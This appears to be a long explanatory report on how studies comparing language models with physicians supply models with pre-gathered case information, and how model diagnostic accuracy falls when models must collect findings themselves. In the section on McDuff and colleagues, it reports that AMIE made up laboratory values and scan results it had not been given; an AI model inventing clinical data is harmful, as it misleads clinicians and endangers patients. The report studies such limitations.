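Even a vignette without answer options ends with a question that gives information away. "What is the most likely diagnosis?" implies that there is a diagnosis, that the facts given are enough to reach it, and that reaching it is the task. A family doctor who hears "I feel tired" knows none of these things, since the patient may just be tired from caring for a new baby.

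This changes the odds before the reader considers any symptoms. In the earlier example, one finding raised the chance of thyroid disease from 10% to 25%. If half of all exam questions about tired women concerned the thyroid, a test-taker who knew this would start at 50%, and the same finding would raise the chance to 75%. Published teaching cases instead shift the odds towards rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. Physicians in a study know that the case is a puzzle, so this clue is available to them as well as to the model. The two may not use it equally, though, since the physicians have spent years seeing patients who mostly had something ordinary.

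Outside medicine, the closest thing to a test of this is GDPval's experiment with shortened prompts, on which GPT-5 did worse. Experts from each occupation wrote the original prompts, and reviewers checked every task at least three times, so the prompts were much clearer than most bosses' instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues cut directions for finding data, advice on how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting instructions. They say that GPT-5 struggled to work out the context. They used an earlier version of the task set, so the scores aren't comparable with the headline results.

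They also ran the opposite experiment, giving GPT-5 more instructions than the task contained. The added prompt included instructions to convert its documents to images and look at them before handing them in. The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%, and it won 5 percentage points more of its comparisons with the professionals' work. Most professionals open a slide deck before sending it to a client without being told to, so instructions like these would probably help a model more than an expert and inflate the comparison.

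As with the short prompts, the paper reports no scores for professionals given the extra instructions, and a fair test would be harder than it sounds. The human work in GDPval came from experts who based the tasks on their own jobs, and they presumably knew the client, the files and the purpose before anyone wrote a prompt. Shortening the prompt would barely affect their work, so the test would need professionals from other companies who had only the prompt.

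## What were models and physicians given in the best-known medical comparisons?

Four of the best-known comparisons of language models with physicians appeared between 2024 and 2026. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and 50 physicians on six diagnostic cases. Much of the same team then ran a trial on treatment decisions, released as *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) and published in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 internists with a version of Google's AMIE on 302 clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) gave a newer OpenAI model many of the same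 cases and then tested its successor on the records of real emergency patients.

In all four studies, other people had gathered the information before the test began. The percentages below can't be compared between rows because the two GPT-4 trials scored written answers against a marking scheme, while the other two studies counted how often the right diagnosis appeared on a list.

| Study | Who prepared the cases | What they contained | What physicians could use | Result |
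|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Clinicians, from real patients, for a 1994 study | History, examination, laboratory results | Usual references; half also had GPT-4 | GPT-4 92%; physicians 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
| Goh and colleagues, management | A panel of experts, from real patients | Case and questions, revealed in stages | Usual references; half also had GPT-4 | GPT-4 43.7%; physicians 35.7%, or 43.0% with GPT-4 |
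| McDuff and colleagues | Hospital physicians, for a teaching conference | History; physicians also saw images and laboratory tables | Nothing at first, then search or AMIE | AMIE 59.1%; physicians 33.6%, or 44.5% with search |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | The staff treating the patients | Text of the hospital record at three stages | The same text | o1 67.1% to 81.6%; physicians 50.0% to 78.9% |

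### Six diagnostic cases

Goh and colleagues took their six diagnostic cases from a 1994 study of computer diagnosis programs. Each case described a real patient and the findings from the first evaluation. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

The team picked from a pool of 105 cases, avoiding very rare diseases and cases with only a few plausible diagnoses. They also replaced phrases that would reveal the disease. "Livedo reticularis", for example, became a purple, red, lacy rash, so that readers had to recognise the sign themselves. Readers didn't have to notice the rash, though, because the case mentioned it.

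The physicians, mostly internists, had an hour to complete as many cases as they could and typically spent about nine minutes on each. All of them could use their usual references, such as Google or UpToDate. For each case they wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders didn't know whose answers they were marking.

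GPT-4 alone did better than physicians with or without access to it. It led those without access by 16 points after statistical adjustment, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' performance, and nobody knows why. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial didn't test any of the explanations its authors proposed.

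GPT-4's 92% score was based mostly on the reasoning around the final diagnosis, so it is not a rate of correct diagnoses. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, the same as one good next step.

The trial is a reasonable test of judgement when the facts are supplied, since the physicians had the same complete cases as GPT-4 and could look things up. The "next steps" came closest to testing information gathering, but physicians received no results from the tests they proposed, so asking for a useless one lost them only a couple of points. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had curated and summarised the cases, which left patient interviewing and data collection untested. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is also a poor guide to current models.

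### Treatment decisions in stages

The second trial was about management, or deciding what to do for a patient, which often has no single right answer. For example, a scan of a hospital patient might happen to show a two-centimetre nodule in the lung. Goh and colleagues explain that an immediate biopsy might be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans might be better for someone with a short life expectancy. If the patient dreads invasive procedures, the doctor might start with a different kind of scan.

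A doctor learns most of these things by talking to the patient, but a vignette writer has to put them in the text. A sentence about missed appointments is then a strong hint that follow-up matters.

The five vignettes came from *Grey Matters*, a series on the medical podcast *Core IM*. A panel that included several of the researchers wrote them. The team adapted the cases for the trial, so neither the 92 physicians nor GPT-4 could have seen them in that form. The physicians received each case one section at a time and couldn't change earlier answers.

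Revealing a case in sections is more realistic than handing it over whole, because nobody can use a later result to answer an earlier question. But it still isn't information gathering, because physicians receive the next section regardless of what they would have asked for. A physician who would have ordered the wrong scan still gets the result of the right one.

For the GPT-4-only test, the researchers pasted the cases and their questions into a prompt. If they pasted a whole case at once, GPT-4 could have read the later findings before answering the early questions, which would have given it an advantage over the physicians.

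GPT-4 alone scored about 7 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, but the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 15.4, so the lead could be due to chance. Physicians who had GPT-4 scored significantly higher than those without it, by 6.5 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, suggests that the contrast with the diagnosis trial could come from the task, the information available, the scoring, or how the physicians used the model.

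The scoring seems to matter, because graders gave credit for appropriate answers and took nothing off for wrong ones, which rewards longer answers. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* found that each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. The physicians with GPT-4 still led by 3.7 points when answer length was taken into account.

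### Three hundred published puzzles

McDuff and colleagues used clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2013 and 2023. At these Massachusetts General Hospital conferences, an expert has to work out the diagnosis from the patient's history and first test results, and pathologists usually supply the final answer. The journal publishes a lightly edited transcript.

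The researchers removed the diagnosis, the expert's discussion and any later scans or biopsies. AMIE received only the history, typically about 1,000 words, while the physicians also saw the scans and tables of laboratory results from admission. The history sometimes described these results in words, but the physicians still had more information overall, which put the AI at a disadvantage. McDuff and colleagues don't know how much larger its lead would have been if it had received everything.

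The physicians, by contrast, first had to list three to ten possible diagnoses without books or the internet. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's ten in 59.1% of cases and on the unaided physicians' lists in 33.6%.

The physicians then tried again, half the time with search engines and other references and half the time with those plus AMIE. With search engines and references alone, they added the right diagnosis to their lists in 37 cases and dropped it in 12, a net gain of about 8 percentage points. AMIE led physicians who could search by about 15 points. When only the first diagnosis on each list counted, it led unaided physicians by 13 points and those who could search by 5.

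The 15-point gap is a better estimate of how AMIE compares with doctors reading the same cases at work, because doctors at work can look things up. The study may underestimate the effect of taking away references, because these physicians had already committed to a list. It may also overestimate the effect, because they had a second look at the case.

AMIE's lead probably isn't explained by its having memorized published cases. On 56 cases that didn't overlap with its training text, AMIE scored 55.4% and unaided physicians scored 34.6%.

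AMIE had no way to gather facts missing from the case text. In a pilot, some clinicians asked it about laboratory values or scans that weren't in the text, and it made them up. McDuff and colleagues therefore warned the physicians in the main study not to ask for anything that the case hadn't presented.

McDuff and colleagues call the cases "puzzles" with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer, and acknowledge that a doctor meeting a patient for the first time could hardly write such a complete and coherent report. The study is therefore good evidence that this version of AMIE, built on Google's PaLM 2 model from 2023, produced better lists of possible diagnoses than internists on difficult cases that someone had already worked up. It leaves open whether AMIE could have worked up the cases itself. Nori and colleagues later tested that skill by turning CPC cases into stepwise encounters.

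### A newer model on old cases

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the company's first model to work through problems step by step before answering. Brodeur and colleagues gave it five sets of written cases and took the physicians' scores from earlier studies.

On 143 clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. The model also did better than McDuff and colleagues' physicians on 101 of the cases they had used.

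Brodeur and colleagues then asked the model which tests to order next. Two physicians judged that it picked the correct test in 87.5% of cases and a helpful one in another 11%. This is some evidence about information gathering, but only about its last step, because by the end of a CPC presentation other doctors have taken the history, done the routine tests and ruled out the obvious diseases. No physicians' scores on this question are available for comparison.

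The 20 cases in the second set come from *Healer*, a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching programme, and unfold over four stages from the first complaint to the test results. Graders marked o1-preview's written reasoning at each stage on a ten-point scale designed for clinical notes. It got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. But the scale measures how well a note documents its author's reasoning, not whether the diagnosis is correct. o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians at listing dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses from the opening information.

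The next two sets were Goh and colleagues' vignettes. On the five management cases, o1-preview's median score was 89%, against 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. On the six diagnostic cases, it scored 97%, against 74% for the physicians, but with so few cases the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Some caution about the 89% is reasonable. Goh and colleagues mixed GPT-4's answers with the physicians' and had graders mark them without knowing the source. For o1-preview, Brodeur and colleagues used two different graders, who marked only the model's answers and presumably knew where they came from. I expect this difference in grading to account for a few points of the 55-point lead, and certainly not most of it.

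The fifth set tested estimates of disease probability. In an earlier study, 553 practitioners had read short primary care cases and estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The model's estimates were modestly better than GPT-4's overall, and much better than both GPT-4's and the practitioners' for one heart case after the test. The practitioners' estimates also varied far more than the model's repeated answers. The researchers had already chosen the test, which left only the step that Bayes's theorem describes, updating the probability after the result.

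Brodeur and colleagues warn that cleaned-up cases may make a model look better than it is, and their warning applies to several of these sets. Their final experiment used data that nobody had prepared for a test.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The researchers chose patients at random from those who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were admitted to general medicine or intensive care. The published paper covers 76 patients, three fewer than the 2024 version. The model was o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024 as the successor to o1-preview.

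For each patient, o1 and two internal medicine attendings read text from the record at three points in the patient's care, and listed up to five diagnoses each time. At triage, a nurse had recorded the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and urgency, and a short note. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, the record also contained a history, an examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning. At admission, the ward or intensive care team added its own history, examination, assessment and plan.

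Two other attendings worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether the author was a human or an AI, they answered "can't tell" for most lists. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
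|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, where o1 led the better physician by only two patients. The graders gave a list exactly the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their disagreements, so the measure is somewhat noisy.

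Since the task was to give a second opinion, o1 and the two physicians read the treating staff's notes, which often included the staff's conclusions. The triage nurse's entry included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes contained the team's own assessment. These notes reveal what the staff suspected much more directly than a record of a blood test ordered at 4 am does.

### What critics object to

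Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, set out the main objections in her newsletter the day after publication (*Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, You Can Know Things, 2026). Her most important point about information gathering is that o1 received the emergency team's work. It didn't interview or examine anyone, choose which tests to order, or decide which patient to see first.

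This is correct, so the experiment can't show how o1 would do in the emergency team's place. But the two physicians received the same text as o1, so the team's work didn't necessarily inflate o1's lead over them. The three stages offer a rough check because each one adds more of the team's work. Between triage and admission, o1 gained 14.5 points while the physicians gained 23.6 and 19.7, so o1's lead shrank as more information was added.

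In Brodeur and colleagues' figures, o1 was further ahead of the two physicians before the admitting team had written its notes. Its lead over their average was about 15 points both at triage and after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and 7 at admission. The paper says the gap was widest at triage, when the least information was available. That is true for Physician 1, but for Physician 2 the gap was widest after the emergency doctor's evaluation.

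This is evidence that o1 didn't need a full, well-prepared record to beat the physicians. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if both sides had to gather information, because even the triage text was supplied, and making a good guess from a short note doesn't require knowing what to ask next. o1 also had less room to improve because it started from a higher score. Models have done badly in other tests of the same early point, including one described by Mass General Brigham in which every model usually failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis.

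Panthagani explains the narrowing lead differently. The two physicians were internists, who usually take over at admission, the stage at which they caught up. Emergency doctors have far more practice at thinking of diagnoses from very little information, and the study didn't test any. WRVO's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) records that National Public Radio corrected a headline on this point. With two physicians, the study can't separate the effect of their specialty from the effect of the information or of their individual skill.

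She also objects to the measure. An emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, so a good list for chest pain starts with heart attack even when heartburn is more likely. With only five places on the list, this can leave no room for the correct diagnosis. Panthagani would rather know how often the AI misses deadly conditions. The paper's closest evidence comes from the *Healer* cases, where o1-preview had no significant lead over physicians on cannot-miss diagnoses, but those were 18 teaching cases, not emergency patients.

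The researchers also acknowledge that o1 and the physicians worked from text alone. Arjun Manrai, one of the senior authors, told Harvard Magazine, in *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks*, that practising physicians also listen to the patient and look at X-rays and heart tracings. Although both sides saw the same text, physicians probably lose more when they can't see or hear the patient, because doing so is a normal part of their work. Brodeur and colleagues also cite studies in which models reasoned less well about images and other non-text data. Using only text therefore probably made o1 look better against the physicians than it would have looked at the bedside. Nobody has measured by how much, and newer models handle sound and video better than o1's generation did.

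### What the emergency result supports

Adam Rodman, another senior author, replies that the result shows the models' diagnostic ability is not "just an artifact" of vignettes (quoted in Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*). The researchers used the records exactly as they appeared in the hospital's system, according to Fortune (2026).

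I think Rodman is right about this, if "vignettes" means tidy prose. Hospital notes are repetitive and incomplete, with important findings buried in them, and o1 still did at least as well as two experienced physicians. This addresses much of the worry that models do well only on polished cases. It doesn't show that models can gather the information themselves, because other people had already asked the questions and run the tests behind the unedited record.

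Rodman told Narang that language models are good at integrating information that a physician has curated, or at collecting it by talking to a patient, but "not at all good" at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient or phoning people for information. According to WRVO, he also doubts that o1 would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. That would be a harder test of reading, since the records o1 was given covered only the start of each patient's stay.

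According to Smithsonian magazine (2026), the model did not triage any patients and the experiment had no effect on anyone's care. Some press coverage went further than the researchers did, with Harvard Magazine reporting that the model "could conduct real world triage in emergency rooms". The hospital had also decided to admit all 76 patients, whereas a triage system would have to deal with the many people who go home the same day as well.

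The comparison is much more relevant to second opinions, the use Rodman has in mind, and o1 was tested under nearly the right conditions for that. Thomas Buckley, who ran much of the analysis, called the model "ancient history" when the paper came out, and the authors expect newer models to do as well or better.

Even for this use, the comparison is incomplete, because Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with two outside physicians but gave no score for the treating team's diagnoses. By admission, the record contained the team's own assessment, and a reader who simply copied it would presumably have scored well. A second opinion is most useful when the first one is wrong, so a hospital would want to know how often o1 was right at admission when the treating team was wrong.

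## What happens to a model's diagnoses when it must collect the findings itself?

In Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment, o1 and the physicians read records that other people had filled in. Other experiments test a model twice on the same cases, once with the complete case and once with only the opening information, so that it must request the rest. The fall in its score is the AI's half of the inflation formula. The main experiments of this kind did not test doctors in both conditions, so they don't measure the human half.

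### Real patients with abdominal pain

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the records of 2,400 patients who had come in with abdominal pain from appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The records came from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where Brodeur and colleagues later found their emergency cases. The model first read the history of the illness, then could ask for the physical examination, laboratory results and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The researchers gave it the radiologists' descriptions of the scans but not their conclusions, which often named the disease.

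In a second version, the models received all the useful results at once. Llama 2 Chat, from Meta, was right in 58.8% of cases when given these results and in 45.5% when it had to ask for them. Two other models built on Llama 2 also did worse when they had to ask. OASST fell from 67.8% to 54.9%, and WizardLM from 65.1% to 53.9%. All three lost about 11 to 13 percentage points.

The models often failed to request obvious examinations and tests. Medical guidelines for all four conditions recommend a physical examination, but WizardLM requested one for only 63.9% of patients. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes, the usual blood test for pancreatitis, in 56.5% of the cases that needed it, and correctly diagnosed only 44.1% of the pancreatitis patients. The models also often diagnosed patients without requesting an abdominal scan, although scans helped them more than any other kind of result for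 three of the four diseases.

Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full information and beat every model by 16 to 25 points. The comparison gave no grounds to claim that the models matched the doctors, so the full information did not inflate any such claim.

The models Hager and colleagues tested date from 2023. They couldn't test GPT-4 because the rules for using these records forbade sending them to outside companies. On judgement, o1 has since done better than the models they tested, using records from the same hospital.

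These older models sometimes diagnosed more accurately with incomplete information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 points when it received only the history and the scan reports, and its accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it received only the history and laboratory results. Presenting the same results in a different order changed its pancreatitis score by up to 18 points.

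Removing normal laboratory results also generally helped Hager's models, whereas the newer models in CPC-Bench did slightly worse without normal findings. Hager's models may have gained because they were bad at reading laboratory results. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 50.1% of high results as high, even with the normal range printed beside each number.

The score on complete cases, S(c, A), therefore depends on how the case is arranged. A confusing arrangement lowers this score, which makes the loss from having to gather the findings look smaller than it would if the case were well organised.

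### Interviewing a simulated patient

In the abdominal cases, the patient's history was already written down. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (2025), Johri, Jeong and colleagues made the models take the history themselves. They started with 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from US licensing exam questions. A second language model played the patient, answering in everyday language from the written case. The model being tested asked about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it was confident of a diagnosis.

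GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis from four options in 82.0% of cases when it read the vignette and in 62.7% when it held the conversation, a loss of 19.3 points. GPT-3.5 lost 19.0 points and a small model from Mistral lost 21.1. A small version of Llama 2 lost the least, 7.6 points, but it scored only 39.5% on the vignettes, where random guessing would have scored 25%.

Johri and colleagues added two conditions that help explain the loss. In one, GPT-4 had to diagnose from the patient's opening message without asking any questions. In the other, it held the full conversation, then diagnosed from a one-paragraph summary of what the patient had revealed.

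| What GPT-4 worked from | Four answer options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Summary of its own conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's opening message only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

The summary was written like a vignette but contained only what had come up in the conversation. The 15.1-point drop from vignette to summary therefore comes mostly from facts that GPT-4 never obtained, or that it received in vaguer words than the vignette used. The remaining 4.2-point drop comes from having the facts scattered over many messages. Without answer options, the two drops are 21.4 and 0.8 points.

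When GPT-4 had no answer options, asking questions doubled its accuracy from 13.3% to 26.4%, but this closed only a little over a third of the gap to its score on the vignettes. Its 82.0% score depended on being given both the vignette and the answer options.

### An oral examination for newer models

Chiu and colleagues tested models more recent than GPT-4 in simulated oral examinations, published in October 2025. In a medical oral exam, the examiner knows the case and the student has to ask for each finding. Chiu and colleagues built a program to play the examiner, using published case reports that physicians had checked (990 according to the main text, 1,152 according to the abstract).

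Each model began with a short description of the patient. It took the history, examined the patient and gave a provisional diagnosis, then ordered tests and gave a final diagnosis. As a control, each model also diagnosed the same cases from complete information. The table shows the share of cases in which the model's first choice was exactly right.

| Model | After history and examination | After ordering tests | Complete case | Loss (points) |
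|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% | 34 |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta | 10% | 16% | 60% | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% | 29 |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% | 26 |

These losses are much larger than the ones Hager and colleagues found, but that doesn't mean newer models are worse at gathering information. Hager's patients all had one of four common diseases, whereas doctors usually publish a case report because something about the patient was unusual.

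Five of the six models also lost fewer points than the internists in Nendaz and colleagues' experiment, who lost 41, though on different cases.

Some of the loss may come from the way the test works. The models may have seen the published reports in training, as Chiu and colleagues acknowledge, and a complete case is probably easier to recognise than a few fragments of it. The case file also holds only what the original doctors recorded, so a sensible request could turn up nothing. If a model asked for a standard blood test that the report didn't mention, the examiner returned a normal value. For other missing investigations, the examiner replied that they were not available. But the models also ordered some very specialised tests, such as genetic ones, that few doctors would have started with.

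### Stopping early and holding on to a first guess

Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to settling on a diagnosis too early and only 90 to inadequate tests. The remaining nine were errors in the diagnostic codes. These categories overlap, because a model whose hypotheses omit the right disease will probably stop once another diagnosis seems to fit.

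The models requested information selectively and missed much of what was relevant. They averaged between 5.5 and 8.9 actions per case, including the steps at which they gave their diagnoses. When they kept a provisional diagnosis as their final one, they became more confident in it, whether or not it was right.

The most detailed evidence on early stopping comes from blood cancers. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes OncoRounds, a test of 20 difficult cases that a specialist wrote from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: a clinic visit, the first days on a hospital ward, and a final stage when genetic and other detailed results become available. In each round the model can request one item at a time, then must give a diagnosis, a list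 of alternatives and a treatment plan.

The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. The overall score is the mean of the scores for the diagnosis, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment. The models were worst at listing alternative diagnoses, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis.

| Round | Average requests | Share of available information obtained | Average score |
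|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic visit | 7.5 | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Hospital ward | 4.2 | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| Detailed results | 1.8 | 25.7% | 51.2% |

In the last round, several models asked for only one or two items before answering. They often left the genetic results unread, although the choice of treatment in these cancers depends on them.

Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. Asking for too little may have limited the models' scores, but better models may instead both ask for more and interpret it better, which would produce the same correlation even if the additional facts contributed little. Giving each model the complete file would have separated the two explanations, but Braitsch and colleagues didn't do this. They also tested no physicians, so OncoRounds supplies only one of the four scores in the inflation formula,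 S(A, A), and can't measure inflation.

The study also looks at whether models held on to their first guess. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the last. But 156 of the 307 diagnoses that started out correct were no longer fully correct by the end, mainly because the answer key became more demanding. In one case of leukaemia, 26 of the 29 models that were right at first lost credit later, mostly because they named the disease without its full genetic subtype and risk class. Some of the 212 probably also named the right disease but without enough detail.

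Models differed greatly in how often they corrected their early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Newer models also tended to score higher overall, which makes it hard to accept Braitsch and colleagues' suggestion that 68% is a barrier that scaling alone is unlikely to remove.

They also compare the models' failures to those of novice doctors, who may stop at the first plausible explanation. The resemblance is only partial, because some of the novices Elstein and Schwarz describe keep collecting data instead.

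A model can stop collecting findings too early and still explain its diagnosis well. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the written reasoning of 17 models on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning, and 91.1% of the answers reached the threshold for high quality. A doctor reading such an answer might not notice that the model had not requested the genetic results.

### Which stage of the work-up is hardest?

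In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases reveal findings in stages, and the models had to give a differential diagnosis first, then choose tests, make a final diagnosis and propose a treatment plan. They did worst on the differential diagnosis. Their failure rates there often exceeded 80%, but all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, according to Mass General Brigham, which led the study.

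The 80% figure makes the models' performance look worse than it was. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that named five of six possible diseases failed. A list also leaves more room for error than a single final diagnosis. On another measure Rao and colleagues used, which appears to give partial credit, accuracy was only about 21 points lower for the differential diagnosis than for the final diagnosis. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores of several models.

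The models in this study were given the next findings regardless of which tests they chose, so they didn't collect any themselves. The result is still relevant to collecting findings, because a model that had to choose its own questions would choose them from this list.

Rao and colleagues tested no clinicians and say their study wasn't designed to compare models with people. Doctors would also struggle to produce a perfect list from the opening information. In the Boston emergency cases, o1 did better than both physicians at triage.

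### Facts that arrive in pieces

A model that collects its own findings gets them one at a time, and this alone can lower its score. Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured the effect outside medicine in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and cut each one into short pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The model didn't have to know what to ask for, because the pieces kept coming until it had solved the task or received everything.

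In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. Someone who reads the whole problem can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the version split into pieces, the melting comes last. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours, then have to abandon that answer when it is given the melting rate.

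Fifteen models did 39% worse on average in these conversations than with the whole instruction, even though a conversation ended in success as soon as the model gave a correct answer, even after wrong ones. As a control, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into a single message as a list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting up the instructions had removed little of the information in them.

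The models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on those early answers, even after later messages contradicted them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Two messages were enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

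Reminding the model of the facts helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the full instruction and 59.1% when it received the instruction in pieces. Adding a final message that repeated all the pieces raised the lower score to 76.6%. GPT-4o's earlier mistakes were still in the conversation and seem to have kept affecting its answers.

In Johri and colleagues' medical conversations, GPT-4 lost only about 4 points because the facts were scattered across the conversation, and far more because it never obtained some of them. Scattering probably does less harm in diagnosis than in programming or arithmetic because a doctor can often recognise a disease with several findings missing, whereas a program or an arithmetic answer is wrong if it ignores a single condition.

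This loss is smaller in newer models. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested, and the models that did best with full instructions didn't necessarily lose the least. A ranking of models on complete cases may therefore poorly predict how they would rank if they had to gather the facts in conversation.

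*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical questions from real patients. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the patients' first questions and 59.0 on their next ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. The follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder, so the drop in scores isn't a clean measure of the effect of conversation.

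Developers can train models to handle information that arrives in pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance on arithmetic problems. On tasks that involve calling other software, five models scored between 27.9% and 45.0% before the training and between 65.5% and 89.0% after it. The smallest model lost some accuracy on complete instructions. The losses measured in 2025 are therefore not necessarily a fixed property of language models.

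Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They argue that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what users mean, and they report that a method for reducing these misunderstandings greatly reduces the losses. This is useful for anyone trying to fix the problem, but it matters less for a comparison with doctors, because patients are also unclear with doctors, and working out what they mean is part of taking a history.

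### When the patient decides what to mention

In the medical tests above, the model led the interview, but members of the public who consult a chatbot about their health usually lead it themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this kind of consultation with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

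When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

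In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points by the time the model made its suggestions, and by at least another 34 between those suggestions and the participants' final answers.

The first loss occurs when the model doesn't get the information it needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage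 in very similar words, and a model told one of them to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss has more to do with communicating a judgement than with gathering information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants, who had to choose between these suggestions in a way that a doctor's patients usually don't, were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

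An untrained person who passes information to and from a model can therefore lose some of it in both directions. The participants had the symptoms written down and still left some out, because they didn't know which ones mattered. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason. People with real symptoms might do better, since they know how they feel and can answer questions that no scenario covers, or they might do worse, since they may be frightened.

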